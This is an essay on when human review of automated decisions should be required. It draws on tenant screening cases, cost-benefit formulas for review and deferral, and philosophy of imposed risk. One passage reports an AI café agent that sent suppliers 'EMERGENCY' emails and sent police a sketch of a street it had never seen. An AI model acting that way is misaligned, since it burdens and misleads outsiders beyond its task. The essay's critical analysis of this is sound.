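# Who Bears the Cost of Errors: A Basis for Requiring Human Review of Automated Decisions

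## What counts as an automated decision, an error and an outside party

Human review of an automated decision means that a person checks a computer system's decision and has the power to change it. Some laws require this for some decisions. One argument for requiring it is that an organisation that automates a decision gets its answers faster and usually more cheaply, while the harm from a wrong answer often falls on somebody else, who never agreed to the risk.

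At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna (a program that carries out tasks over many steps by itself) orders the stock and sets the prices. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests what AI models can do, gave Luna a budget of $100,000. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, and the shop had by then lost around $13,000 from all causes. Andon Labs chose to let Luna do the ordering, and it bears the cost of the unsold candles.

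Mary Louis applied for a flat whose management company screened tenants with SafeRent, a service that scores applicants and reports the result to the landlord. Her score was too low. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*, she had a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years, a housing voucher and a cosigner with good credit, but none of these helped. Fortune (2024) reported that the management company told her, "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening," and that she ended up in a home that cost $200 more, in an area she liked less. She sued and the case settled, so no court ruled on whether the score was wrong. If it was, she paid for the error in extra rent and had to sue to recover any of that money.

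The two programs work differently inside, but each takes in information and returns an answer that takes effect without anyone having to check it. The relevant difference is who loses when the answer is bad. Louis's position is common. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that enforces consumer finance law, analysed more than 24,000 complaints about tenant screening and stated that "renters bear the costs of errors and false information" in the reports.

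### When a decision is automated

A decision is automated when a computer system decides a particular case and no person has to consider that case first. The system need not involve AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

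A textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, sorts automation by where the rule comes from. People may write the rule and have software apply it, as when a benefits agency turns its eligibility policy into code. Software may learn to copy judgements that people used to make informally, as some essay-grading programs do. Or software may search past data for what best predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and a lender then uses the prediction to decide. A clerk could apply a predictive rule by hand, so this third type may automate only the making of the rule.

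Decisions are harder to classify when a person is involved. SafeRent argued in court that it merely scored applicants and left the choice to landlords. Louis's management company said it could not override the score. Taken together, these statements imply that nobody made the decision. A sensible test is what the organisation does with the output. The decision-maker is the organisation that deploys the system and acts on its output, here the landlord's side, and SafeRent is its supplier. If staff routinely follow the score, the decision is automated whatever the contract calls it. The EDPS similarly recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

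The same product can therefore produce an automated decision at one building and a human decision next door. In their opinion piece *Populist Candidates Need More Tech Policy*, Hassard and McElroy (2026) write that over a third of landlords follow the recommendation without any human review.

### Wrong against someone, wrong in their favour

A system can wrongly decide against a person or in their favour. The usual labels for these errors, false positive and false negative, are confusing because a "positive" result favours the person in a job application but counts against them in a fraud check. An adverse decision is one that goes against the person concerned, such as a refusal, removal, dismissal or penalty, whether it is right or wrong.

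The two errors tend to harm different people. A landlord who accepts a tenant who then stops paying loses rent. A landlord who rejects a tenant who would have paid loses very little if another applicant is waiting, but the person turned away has to pay another application fee and keep looking. Such a landlord would probably care more about avoiding bad tenants than about wrongly rejecting good ones, and the market seems roughly consistent with that. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022) concluded that incentives favour thorough collection of negative information over accuracy, partly because a manual check costs about $7, while an automated record rarely costs more than $1. The report drew on a sample of 17 companies, and the agency could not say how representative they were.

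Errors in someone's favour can also hurt outsiders. A child protection agency that uses software to screen reports of abuse may wrongly separate a family, or it may wrongly leave the parents alone, which favours them but harms the child.

A decision is an error when it differs from what the decision-maker's own stated aim requires, given the true facts. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee. The entry was true in a way, and the software may have applied its rule perfectly, but it still makes sense to call the result an error. Errors can come from bad data, a bug, or a prediction that holds for most people but fails for a particular person. For example, an insurer that charges more for bright red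 sports cars may be right about their drivers in general but wrong about a careful one.

This standard does not cover objections to the aim itself. If a landlord wants to refuse everyone who has ever faced an eviction filing, including those who won in court, an applicant may call that unjust, but a reviewer who applies the landlord's policy will find nothing to correct.

Wrong predictions are also hard to detect in practice. A landlord who turns someone away never learns whether she would have paid, so the landlord's accounts reveal wrongly accepted tenants but not wrongly rejected ones. Applicants often cannot identify the mistake either. In CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026), Dillon Forst, a former mortgage banker, described how an apartment community approved his family and then held up the move over income verification, even after an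 employee acknowledged a calculation error. Forst could check the calculation but not the software, and his account does not show whether a program or a person made the error.

### Who bears the error cost

The error cost is the harm that a wrong decision causes, whoever bears it. It includes lost money, lost time, and a worse home or job. The error cost allocation is how that harm is divided between the decision-maker and everyone else. Economists use the term externality for any part that falls on someone other than the party that chose the activity. An externality can arise without anyone intending it or breaking a law. The landlord picks the screening service because it is quick, without considering the extra rent that a wrongly rejected applicant pays.

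The organization that automates a decision can also bear most of the cost of errors. Banks use statistical models to spot card fraud, and US law caps an individual's liability for stolen card details at $50 under certain conditions. The bank therefore bears most of the cost of the model's errors, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives this as the reason banks tend to deploy such models on cost grounds without giving customers a way to contest them. Customers still bear some of the cost, for example when a card stops working abroad. Who bears the cost depends on law and circumstance, and automation alone does not determine it.

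An outside party is anyone who bears harm from a decision without having agreed to the risk. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, is not always an outside party. For example, some drivers let their insurer install a recording device in the car in return for a lower price if they drive well. They are decision subjects because software judges their driving, but they chose the arrangement and could have declined it, so they are not outside parties, or at least not clearly so.

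A rejected flat applicant is a decision subject who made no such choice. She chose to apply for the flat, but the landlord chose the screener, and the CFPB found that applicants cannot easily work out in advance which company will report on them. Applicants often pay for the report through the application fee, so a person can pay for a service without having chosen it. How far her signature on the form counts as consent is a separate and difficult question.

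Bystanders are outside parties too, though they are not the subject of any decision and so have none to appeal. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The eggs were the company's loss, like the candles. But PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that one of Mona's deliveries arrived at 5 a.m. and brought in a barista on his day off. The agent also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own orders, and sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen to support a permit for outdoor seating. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected that such experiments "steal time from people" who never opted in, and argued that a human should stay in the loop for actions that affect others. So even ordering stock, a low-stakes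 task, can burden outsiders.

### Forms of human involvement

"A human in the loop" covers arrangements that protect different people at different times.

In prior review, a person checks the decision before it takes effect. The EDPS considers this timing critical because the person can still prevent the harm. Some screening firms do a partial version, with staff contacting the courthouse or looking for an obviously wrong name before the report goes out. Only five of the 17 companies in the CFPB's sample advertised any manual verification, and some firms may do it only after a consumer disputes the record.

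Review on request happens after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. She first has to know that something went wrong, and Shelterforce (2025) reported that many tenants never find out why a landlord declined them. If she does dispute the decision, the screening company has 30 days to respond, and The Markup pointed out that the landlord may have let the flat to someone else by then. The interim loss is the harm a person suffers between a wrong decision and its correction.

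It also matters whether the reviewer reopens the record or the decision based on it. A tenant-screening company can correct its record while the landlord's refusal stands. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, surveyed lawyers, advocates and counsellors. In its *New report examines how abuse and bias in tenant screening harm renters*, respondents said that disputes had no effect because landlords ignored them. People in those jobs mostly see the cases that went badly, so their answers are poor evidence of how often this happens, but they show that a right to correct a file is weaker than a right to a fresh decision.

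In general monitoring, staff watch the system as a whole by tracking its error rates or looking for patterns in a sample of past decisions. This may help future applicants, but it helps someone already rejected only if her file is in the sample and somebody acts on it.

Finally, a human may decide with machine advice. Police in Durham, England, adopted a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Where it is strong enough, a decision made with machine advice becomes an automated decision.

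Whatever form human review takes, it matters only if it changes outcomes. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that she finds and corrects. A wrongful override is a reversal of a decision that was right. A reviewer who reads the file but has no authority to overrule the system has a catch rate of zero. Louis's management company described itself as being in this position.

### The argument in steps

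With the shop and the landlord in mind, the argument for mandatory review goes like this:

1. Automating a decision buys speed at some risk of error.
2. Whoever gains the speed may not bear the errors.
3. Those who do bear the errors did not agree to the risk.
4. Therefore the decision-maker may not settle alone how much error to accept for how much speed.
5. Therefore a human must review the decision.

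Few people doubt that automation speeds up decisions. Whether it adds errors is a question of fact. The people it replaces also made mistakes, so its error rate should be compared with theirs.

The claim that gains and losses fall on different parties can be disputed on economic grounds. Applicants may also like a quick answer, and a decision-maker that spends more on care may charge them higher prices to cover the expense. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises this second possibility and adds that the firm could accept less profit instead. The claim that outside parties never agreed depends on what counts as agreement, since tenants do sign the form.

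Step 4 follows from the first three only with a moral premise that the list leaves out, roughly that nobody may weigh other people's losses against their own gains and then act on their own conclusion. Someone who thinks a large enough total benefit justifies the risk will reject that premise.

Step 5 is the easiest to doubt. It does not specify what form of review is required, and a rule that made landlords pay for wrongful rejections might answer the same complaint without any reviewer. The EDPS, although it favours oversight, also states that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. In addition, the reviewer usually works for the decision-maker. If the complaint is that the landlord alone decides the trade-off, having the landlord's employee read the file does not answer it unless someone outside has a say in what she must check and when she must overrule the decision.

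## When human review is worth its cost, and to whom

A landlord deciding whether staff should check the software's rejections can compare the cost of the checks with the savings. Some of those savings go to applicants, so a landlord who looks only at the firm's own accounts will miss them. Writing the comparison down shows when leaving them out changes the decision.

### The two conditions

Suppose a person checks each adverse decision before it takes effect. Whether this is worthwhile depends on eight quantities:

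- p, the probability that the decision is wrong
- r, the catch rate
- w, the wrongful override rate (the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses)
- Ld, the loss that a wrong decision causes the decision-maker
- Lo, the loss that it causes everyone else
- c, the cost of the reviewer's time
- d, the cost of the delay
- K, the cost of a wrongful override

The decision-maker pays c and d every time. With probability r × p the decision was wrong and the reviewer catches it, which saves the decision-maker Ld. With probability w × (1 − p) the decision was right and the reviewer reverses it anyway, which costs K. In the remaining cases the review changes nothing. So a decision-maker who counts only its own losses will review if

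r × p × Ld > c + d + w(1 − p)K

Someone who counts everybody's losses adds Lo to the left side and leaves the right side alone:

r × p × (Ld + Lo) > c + d + w(1 − p)K

If human review costs less than it saves the decision-maker, the decision-maker will provide it without a law. The case for a legal requirement applies when review costs more than that but less than it saves the decision-maker and applicants together. Review is then worth having, but the decision-maker has no financial reason to provide it. This range of costs disappears when errors cost outsiders nothing, and it is narrow for card fraud, where the bank already bears most of the cost of errors.

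Both conditions assume that catching an error prevents the whole loss, which is plausible only if the decision hasn't taken effect yet. They also assume that the decision-maker bears every cost of reviewing. If applicants bear some of the cost of delay, review is a bit cheaper for the landlord than the first condition implies.

Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) derives a similar condition for an online video company that uses software to match adverts to videos. Supervision is worthwhile when the chance of an error, times the share of decisions checked, times the benefit of correcting a wrong decision, exceeds the cost of the supervisors. The model assumes that supervisors never make mistakes, and it counts only the benefit to the company. The post mentions costs "incurred outside the organisation" as a reason to keep a human involved, but the formula doesn't include them.

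### A landlord with 10,000 rejections

The figures in this example are invented. Software rejects 10,000 applicants for flats, and 4% of the rejections are wrong. A reviewer would catch 60% of the wrong rejections and mistakenly reverse 1% of the correct ones. A wrongful rejection costs the landlord $200, perhaps because the flat stands empty for a few more days, and costs the applicant $3,000 in higher rent, fees and lost time. Each review costs $40 in staff time and $10 in delay. Wrongly reversing a rejection costs $500, because the landlord gets a tenant it was right to refuse.

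| | Per rejection | All 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff time | $40.00 | $400,000 |
| Delay | $10.00 | $100,000 |
| 96 wrongful overrides | $4.80 | $48,000 |
| **Total cost of review** | **$54.80** | **$548,000** |
| Landlord's savings from 240 caught errors | $4.80 | $48,000 |
| Applicants' savings from the same errors | $72.00 | $720,000 |
| **Total savings** | **$76.80** | **$768,000** |

The landlord would pay $54.80 to review each rejection and save only $4.80, so it won't review them. Everyone together, including the landlord, would save $76.80 from the same review, a net gain of $22.

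Even if the reviewer caught every error, review would not be worth its cost to the landlord, because it would save only $8 per case. It would not be worth it if the reviewer worked for free either, since the delay and the wrongful overrides would still cost $14.80.

The error rate would have to be much higher. Solving either condition for p gives a break-even error rate of

(c + d + wK) / (rL + wK)

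where L is whichever loss one is counting. For the landlord, L is $200 and the break-even rate is 44%. Counting all losses, L is $3,200 and the rate is about 2.9%. A law that requires review would therefore do some good at any error rate between 2.9% and 44%, at least on these figures.

However, review is not worth its cost, even counting everyone's losses, if the reviewer catches fewer than about 43% of the errors or if a wrongful override costs more than about $2,800. A landlord who has had to evict someone may think the $500 assumed for a wrongful override is far too low.

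### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The landlord could review only the rejections most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 8,000 of them each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other 2,000 each have a 16% chance, so the average is still 4%. Reviewing just the doubtful 2,000 produces an overall net gain of $506,000. Reviewing all 10,000 produces only $220,000, because the other 8,000 reviews cost $286,000 more than they save. The landlord still wouldn't choose to review the doubtful group, since each of those reviews would save it $19.20 and cost it $54.20.

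Selective review also leaves some people out. About 80 applicants in the low-risk group were wrongly rejected, and the reviewer would have caught 48 of those errors.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of selection for decades under the name "reject option", where "reject" means that the software declines to answer a question. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for when to withhold an answer. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a withheld answer carries a fixed penalty of 0.2, the software should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this out for yes-or-no questions. The software answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and withholds an answer in between. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject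 Option* (2021), adds that the penalty for withholding must be higher than for a correct answer and lower than for a wrong one, since otherwise the software should always withhold or never do so.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to referring a case, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer never makes mistakes. With a perfect reviewer, both earlier conditions reduce to p > (c + d)/L. The landlord would then want a human to review any rejection made with less than 75% confidence, and someone counting all losses would want review below 98.4%. With the fallible reviewer from the example, the thresholds are 56% and about 97.1%. So the landlord would let a rejection made with 90% confidence go out unreviewed, but a person should review it if the applicant's losses count.

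*Removable Defects* (2026) describes Chow's threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". An engineer can estimate how sure the software is, but how sure it should be depends on what mistakes cost and who assesses that cost.

All of this depends on the software's confidence being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. This is a serious problem for tenant screening because the landlord has no record of wrongful rejections to check the estimates against.

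### Whose losses go into the cost table

Chow's rule in its simple form treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, dealt with errors that have different costs. The method is to make a table with a cost for each combination of decision and truth, and then pick the decision with the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, a lender should refuse an applicant when the probability of default is above

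cost of wrongly refusing / (cost of wrongly refusing + cost of wrongly accepting)

A lender can therefore have good reason to refuse someone who will probably repay. Elkan discusses a well-known German credit dataset that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. With those costs, the bank refuses anyone whose chance of default is above the threshold of 1/6, or about 17%.

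The 1 in that table is the bank's lost profit. Elkan objected that the table's entries had inconsistent baselines, and proposed measuring them all from "the state of the agent" before the decision. This fixes the bank's accounting, but both versions omit the refused applicant's loss. If she loses 4 on the same scale, wrongly refusing her costs 5 in total and the threshold rises to 50%. The bank would then lend to many people it now turns away, without any change to the software's predictions.

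The mathematics allows her loss to be included. Elkan says that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. But the people who fill in the table tend to work for the decision-maker. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial on detecting card fraud, calls the quantity to optimise a "business metric". *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that firms define the loss with "business, control, and risk owners", a list that doesn't include the customers whose documents the software reads.

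The tenant example can go into a table of this kind too, and doing so exposes something that the two conditions hid. They compared rejecting an applicant with reviewing her, but the landlord could also just accept her. Assume that the reviewer is equally good on every case. The cheapest option then depends on the chance that the applicant would be a good tenant:

| Losses counted | Reject without review | Review | Accept without review |
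| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landlord's only | below 44% | 44% to 77% | above 77% |
| Everyone's | below 2.9% | 2.9% to 25% | above 25% |

If everyone's losses count, an applicant with a 30% chance of being a good tenant should get the flat. Sending her to a reviewer who misses 40% of good applicants would be worse. This is a slight problem for the argument that error costs justify human review, because for some people changing the software's threshold is the better fix. How many people depends heavily on the cost of a bad tenant. If it is $5,000 instead of $500, review is best for applicants whose chance of being a good tenant is between about 5% and 79%.

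### Reviewers who also make mistakes

Human reviewers are sometimes worse than the software on the cases that the software handles poorly. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it would be better to use the program's prediction.

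They called their alternative "learning to defer". The software learns from data when to pass a case to a person so that the two together perform best, given the person's weaknesses. Chow's reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. The person's bias matters as well as their accuracy. If a leasing agent is prejudiced against applicants with housing vouchers, sending her more of their files may hurt them.

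Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a practical way to train software to defer some cases to a human. They treat "ask the human" as one more answer the software can give, with its own cost. When all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the software's best guess. A program that is only 60% sure should still decide for itself if the reviewer gets 55% of similar cases right. Asking usually isn't free, so *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests setting the cost of a deferral to the expert's chance of error, suitably weighted, plus a fixed amount.

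The value of human review also depends on what the reviewer sees. Madras and colleagues assume that the human has information the program lacks. For example, a reviewer who read Mary Louis's reference might have learned something that her score did not show. Collecting such information costs money. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the software selects which extra information to buy for each expert, since the same document may help one and be useless to another.

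Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a rule very close to the second condition above. Their software predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon on a given day. They set the cost of missing a warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to the expert if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" if that chance is above 33%. The costs are illustrative, not measured, but the 100 reflects a decision to count harm to the fish.

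The results suggest that low thresholds are hard to apply well. Yu and colleagues built an elaborate estimator of the software's errors, which ranked risky days slightly better than the software's own confidence did. But it cost more, 0.567 per day against 0.416 for Chow's rule, and sent 44% of days to the expert, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. They note that it had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples. Counting outsiders' losses also lowers the threshold (from 44% to 2.9% for the landlord), so the estimates have to be good in a range where errors are rare and data about them scarce.

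They also calculated that review would raise overall accuracy only if the expert was right on more than about 93% of the cases sent to her, which was the software's own accuracy on those cases. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so a less accurate reviewer could still be worth having if she caught the serious ones.

### Posner's version for courts and agencies

Lawyers had a similar idea before most of this work on software. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, argued that legal procedure should minimise the sum of error costs and direct costs, such as the time of judges, lawyers and litigants. It would be wasteful to spend another dollar on procedure to avoid 99 cents' worth of error.

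Posner asked whether an agency should have to give a trial-like hearing to people who face deportation or the loss of a licence. His method is to multiply the probability of an error by the harm it would do, estimate how much of that expected harm a hearing would prevent, and compare the result with the cost of the hearing. This is the second condition, with a hearing in place of a reviewer. It also explains why the stakes matter whether or not the law calls the decision a punishment. Posner thought the existing legal discussion relied on either a "purely visceral sense of fairness" or formal labels.

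The first condition has a counterpart in his discussion of accidents. A company occasionally injures strangers it cannot bargain with in advance, and it could prevent many of these injuries by buying inexpensive safety devices. But it only cares about the injuries it expects to pay for, so if courts sometimes fail to hold it liable, it will buy too few devices. The landlord in the example bears $200 of a $3,200 loss, or about 6%, and so buys no review. Making the landlord compensate people it wrongly rejects would be another way to correct this.

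### Problems with the model

The losses of outsiders are hard to price. Posner conceded that his method would rarely give more than "crude approximations", which may not be enough here. In the tenant example, review is worthwhile overall only if a wrongful rejection costs the applicant at least $2,083. An applicant who pays $150 a month more in rent for a year loses $1,800, which is below that threshold. Another $400 for application fees and days off work to view flats brings the loss to $2,200, which is above it. The result can therefore depend on whether the estimate includes the days off, and a landlord who makes the estimate has a reason to leave them out.

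Part of the applicant's loss may also be someone else's gain. When flats are scarce, a reviewer who corrects a wrongful rejection gives the applicant a flat that would have gone to the next person in the queue, who must keep looking. This moves much of the $3,000 loss from one applicant to another, and a sum of everyone's losses should leave that part out. Review would still do some good if the first applicant needed the flat more or would be the better tenant, but perhaps not $3,000 worth. The example works best in a market with enough flats, where a wrongful rejection leaves one flat empty and one person badly housed.

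*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* advises using monetary estimates only where evidence supports them, and otherwise classifying errors by severity and reporting how often each class occurs. This is more honest than inventing a dollar figure, but somebody still has to decide how many reviews are worth paying for to prevent one severe error.

The model also treats errors as independent, even though a single faulty rule can produce hundreds. Suppose 300 of the landlord's 400 wrongful rejections happened because the software counts dismissed eviction cases as evictions. An average catch rate of 60% is then misleading, because a reviewer who knows to look for dismissed cases may catch nearly all 300, while one who accepts the software's interpretation of the court record may catch none.

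Shared errors are also cheaper to deal with in bulk. If a reviewer checks 100 rejections at random and spots this mistake in 60% of the files that contain it, she has about an 84% chance of finding at least one. That costs around $5,000, compared with $548,000 for reviewing everyone. Once she finds the fault, the landlord can fix the software and reopen the old files. Robohub also points out that a human checker can raise the alarm when an algorithm suddenly gets worse. Both points favour monitoring a sample over reviewing each case, at least for faults that many cases share. Sampling doesn't help an applicant whose file contains a one-off mistake, such as a mistyped income.

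The catch rate also depends on how hard the reviewer tries. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models a user who gets a prediction from an algorithm and can then make an effort to judge the particular case. A bad decision harms a third party. When the algorithm's manufacturer bears all the liability for that harm, the user makes no effort because she has nothing to gain from it. The model is purely theoretical, but the landlord's position is similar. Proper review would cost the landlord a net $50 per rejection. If staff instead glance at each file for $5, cause no delay and catch 5% of the errors, the net cost to the landlord is $4.60. A glance may well be enough to comply if the law only requires a human to review the decision. The combined net gain to everyone falls from $22 to $1.40. How often real reviewers catch errors has to be measured, but the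 landlord has an incentive to spend little on review.

Finally, in this model, who bears the loss from an error affects what the decision-maker will do, but not how bad the error is or how much review is worth overall. Suppose the two losses in the example were swapped, so that a wrongful rejection cost the landlord $3,000 and the applicant $200. The total would still be $3,200, and review would still be worth $76.80 to everyone together. The only difference is that the landlord would now save $72 per review and would pay for it voluntarily.

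Posner accepted adding up costs without regard to who bears them. He noted that the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases treats a dollar lost by someone wrongly held liable as equal to a dollar lost by someone wrongly denied compensation, and he regarded comparisons between different people's utility as arbitrary. One could give the applicant's dollars more weight because she probably has fewer of them, but that reason would apply equally if she had knowingly accepted the risk. The claim that her loss is worse because she never agreed to the risk needs a moral argument beyond the sum of costs.

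## Why risks imposed without consent are held to a stricter standard

Many people think a loss is worse when someone else chose to take the risk. If they are right, a rejected applicant's loss should either get extra weight when harms are added up or limit what the total can justify.

For the landlord with 10,000 rejections, giving each applicant's loss double weight lowers the error rate at which review becomes worthwhile from about 2.9% to about 1.5%. But it isn't obvious why the weight should be two rather than 1.1 or 50.

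### Starr's factor of 1,000

The best-known estimate, from Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), is that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Starr inferred this from accident records rather than by asking people, assuming that society finds an acceptable balance of benefit and risk by trial and error.

For each activity, he plotted the risk of death per hour of exposure against the benefit per person in dollars. He took the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as skiing, to be roughly what people spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one to be what it added to their income. The curve for voluntary activities lay about three orders of magnitude above the curve for involuntary ones, which is the source of the 1,000 figure.

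Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. Starr thought that risk rose with about the cube of the benefit for both voluntary and involuntary activities. His involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had placed the natural hazards point arbitrarily because he assigned it no benefit. Without that point, the best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. Those curves cross, so no single ratio separates them. On these fits, doubling the benefit would divide the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk by about 18.

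Starr's data points were unreliable. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another defensible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen agreed that people seem to care whether they can control or avoid a risk, but they considered any numerical ratio speculative. Starr had included caveats, but people who cited him often left them out.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought that current risks were too high. One civic group doesn't represent the public, but its members' answers cast doubt on Starr's premise, because people may live with risks they never accepted.

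Even a reliable ratio would describe only people's attitudes, and only their attitudes to risks of death, not of higher rent. Multiplying the applicant's $3,000 loss by 1,000 would justify reviewing every rejection even if only about one in 33,000 was wrong, which hardly anyone would want. The argument requires a reason why imposed losses are worse.

### Fletcher on unequal risks

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American law professor George Fletcher examined tort law, which determines when someone who injures another must pay. He argued that victims have a right to recover damages when they are harmed by a nonreciprocal risk, one "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks they impose in return. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot who causes a collision owes the other compensation only if he flew carelessly. People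 on the ground pose no danger to planes overhead, so if a plane crashes into a house, the homeowner can recover damages even if the pilot did nothing wrong.

One of Fletcher's main cases is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage. He made the right choice, since leaving would have been foolhardy, but the court still made the defendant pay. Fletcher concluded that whether a risk is worth taking and who should bear the loss are different questions. He contrasted this view with the "paradigm of reasonableness", under which a victim must absorb the loss if the risk's benefits exceeded its costs. Posner's sum of costs falls under this paradigm. Fletcher (1986) later described reciprocity as Kantian and reasonableness as utilitarian in *This Week's Citation Classic*.

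He saw in the cases a principle of equal security, under which everyone has a right to as much security from risk as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People must put up with the background risks they all impose on each other, such as those from ordinary driving or keeping pets. Someone who adds to these risks owes compensation to whoever gets hurt.

Tenant screening is a less clear example of a one-sided risk, because the applicant also exposes the landlord to the risk that she won't pay, which is why he screens her. But he can investigate her and turn her away, while she can't investigate or refuse his software. A wrongly rejected applicant would also have been a good tenant, so she bore a large risk and imposed a small one, though nobody knew this at the time.

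Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for nonreciprocity. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. These considerations seem to suit tenant screening better. The landlord chose the software and gains from its speed, while the applicant could have avoided the software only by looking for housing elsewhere. She therefore has a complaint whether or not she and the landlord imposed equal risks on each other.

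Fletcher also allowed excuses. In one case, a man honked his horn in thick fog to warn a tug, without knowing that its captain was expecting a signal just like it. The captain steered towards the sound and ran aground, and the court excused the man because he couldn't have known. A landlord who knows that 4% of his rejections are wrong has no such excuse. A landlord who has never measured the rate might claim ignorance, but accepting that excuse would reward landlords for not measuring.

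### Nozick on paying afterwards

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of individual rights and a minimal state, raised the question of why anyone needs permission to impose a risk if payment can make up for the harm. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) quotes his standard for full compensation, which is that the victim ends up no worse off than if the act had never happened.

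Nozick argued against a rule that would let people injure others as long as they paid compensation afterward, partly because people fear some injuries even when they know they would be fully compensated. Such a rule would frighten many people who are never injured, and payments to the injured wouldn't compensate them for that fear.

He considered three policies for acts that only risk violating someone's rights. The state could prohibit the act, permit it if the person responsible compensates those actually harmed, or permit it if that person compensates everyone put at risk. He did not think a theory of rights determines how probable a violation must be before one policy should replace another.

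His standard for compensation also raises a problem for refusals. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects has lost a fee and some time compared with never having applied, but she has lost a flat compared with a correct decision. The landlord could say that he never owed her a flat and so has taken almost nothing from her. This reply is much weaker when an employer dismisses someone or an agency stops her benefits, because she loses something she already had. Counting the whole $3,000 as harm requires the separate claim that an applicant is entitled to have the landlord apply his own policy correctly, which is plausible, especially if she paid for the check.

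### Hansson on justification to the person exposed

The Swedish philosopher Hansson, who wrote *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that stands unless something outweighs it. In his view, a benefit to other people isn't enough to outweigh it. The exposure has to be part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

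Technical writers often use "risk" to mean an expected value, one of several meanings listed in Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). A rejected applicant with a 4% chance of having wrongly lost $3,000 has an expected loss of $120, whether or not she agreed to the risk and no matter who profits from it. To satisfy Hansson's test, the landlord has to show more than a low expected loss. He might do so by showing that automated screening gives applicants faster answers or lower fees, and that they get a fair share of the savings. He would have a hard time showing this to someone whom the software repeatedly rejects because of the same mistake.

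### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualists also hold that a rule must be justifiable to each person. According to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection usually prevails. Endörfer asks, for example, whether one may kill Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection prevails because the others' small complaints don't add up to a large one.

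It matters when a person objects to a risk. On the ex ante view, she objects beforehand, when she faces only a chance of harm. On the ex post view, the harm that somebody will foreseeably suffer counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who that will be.

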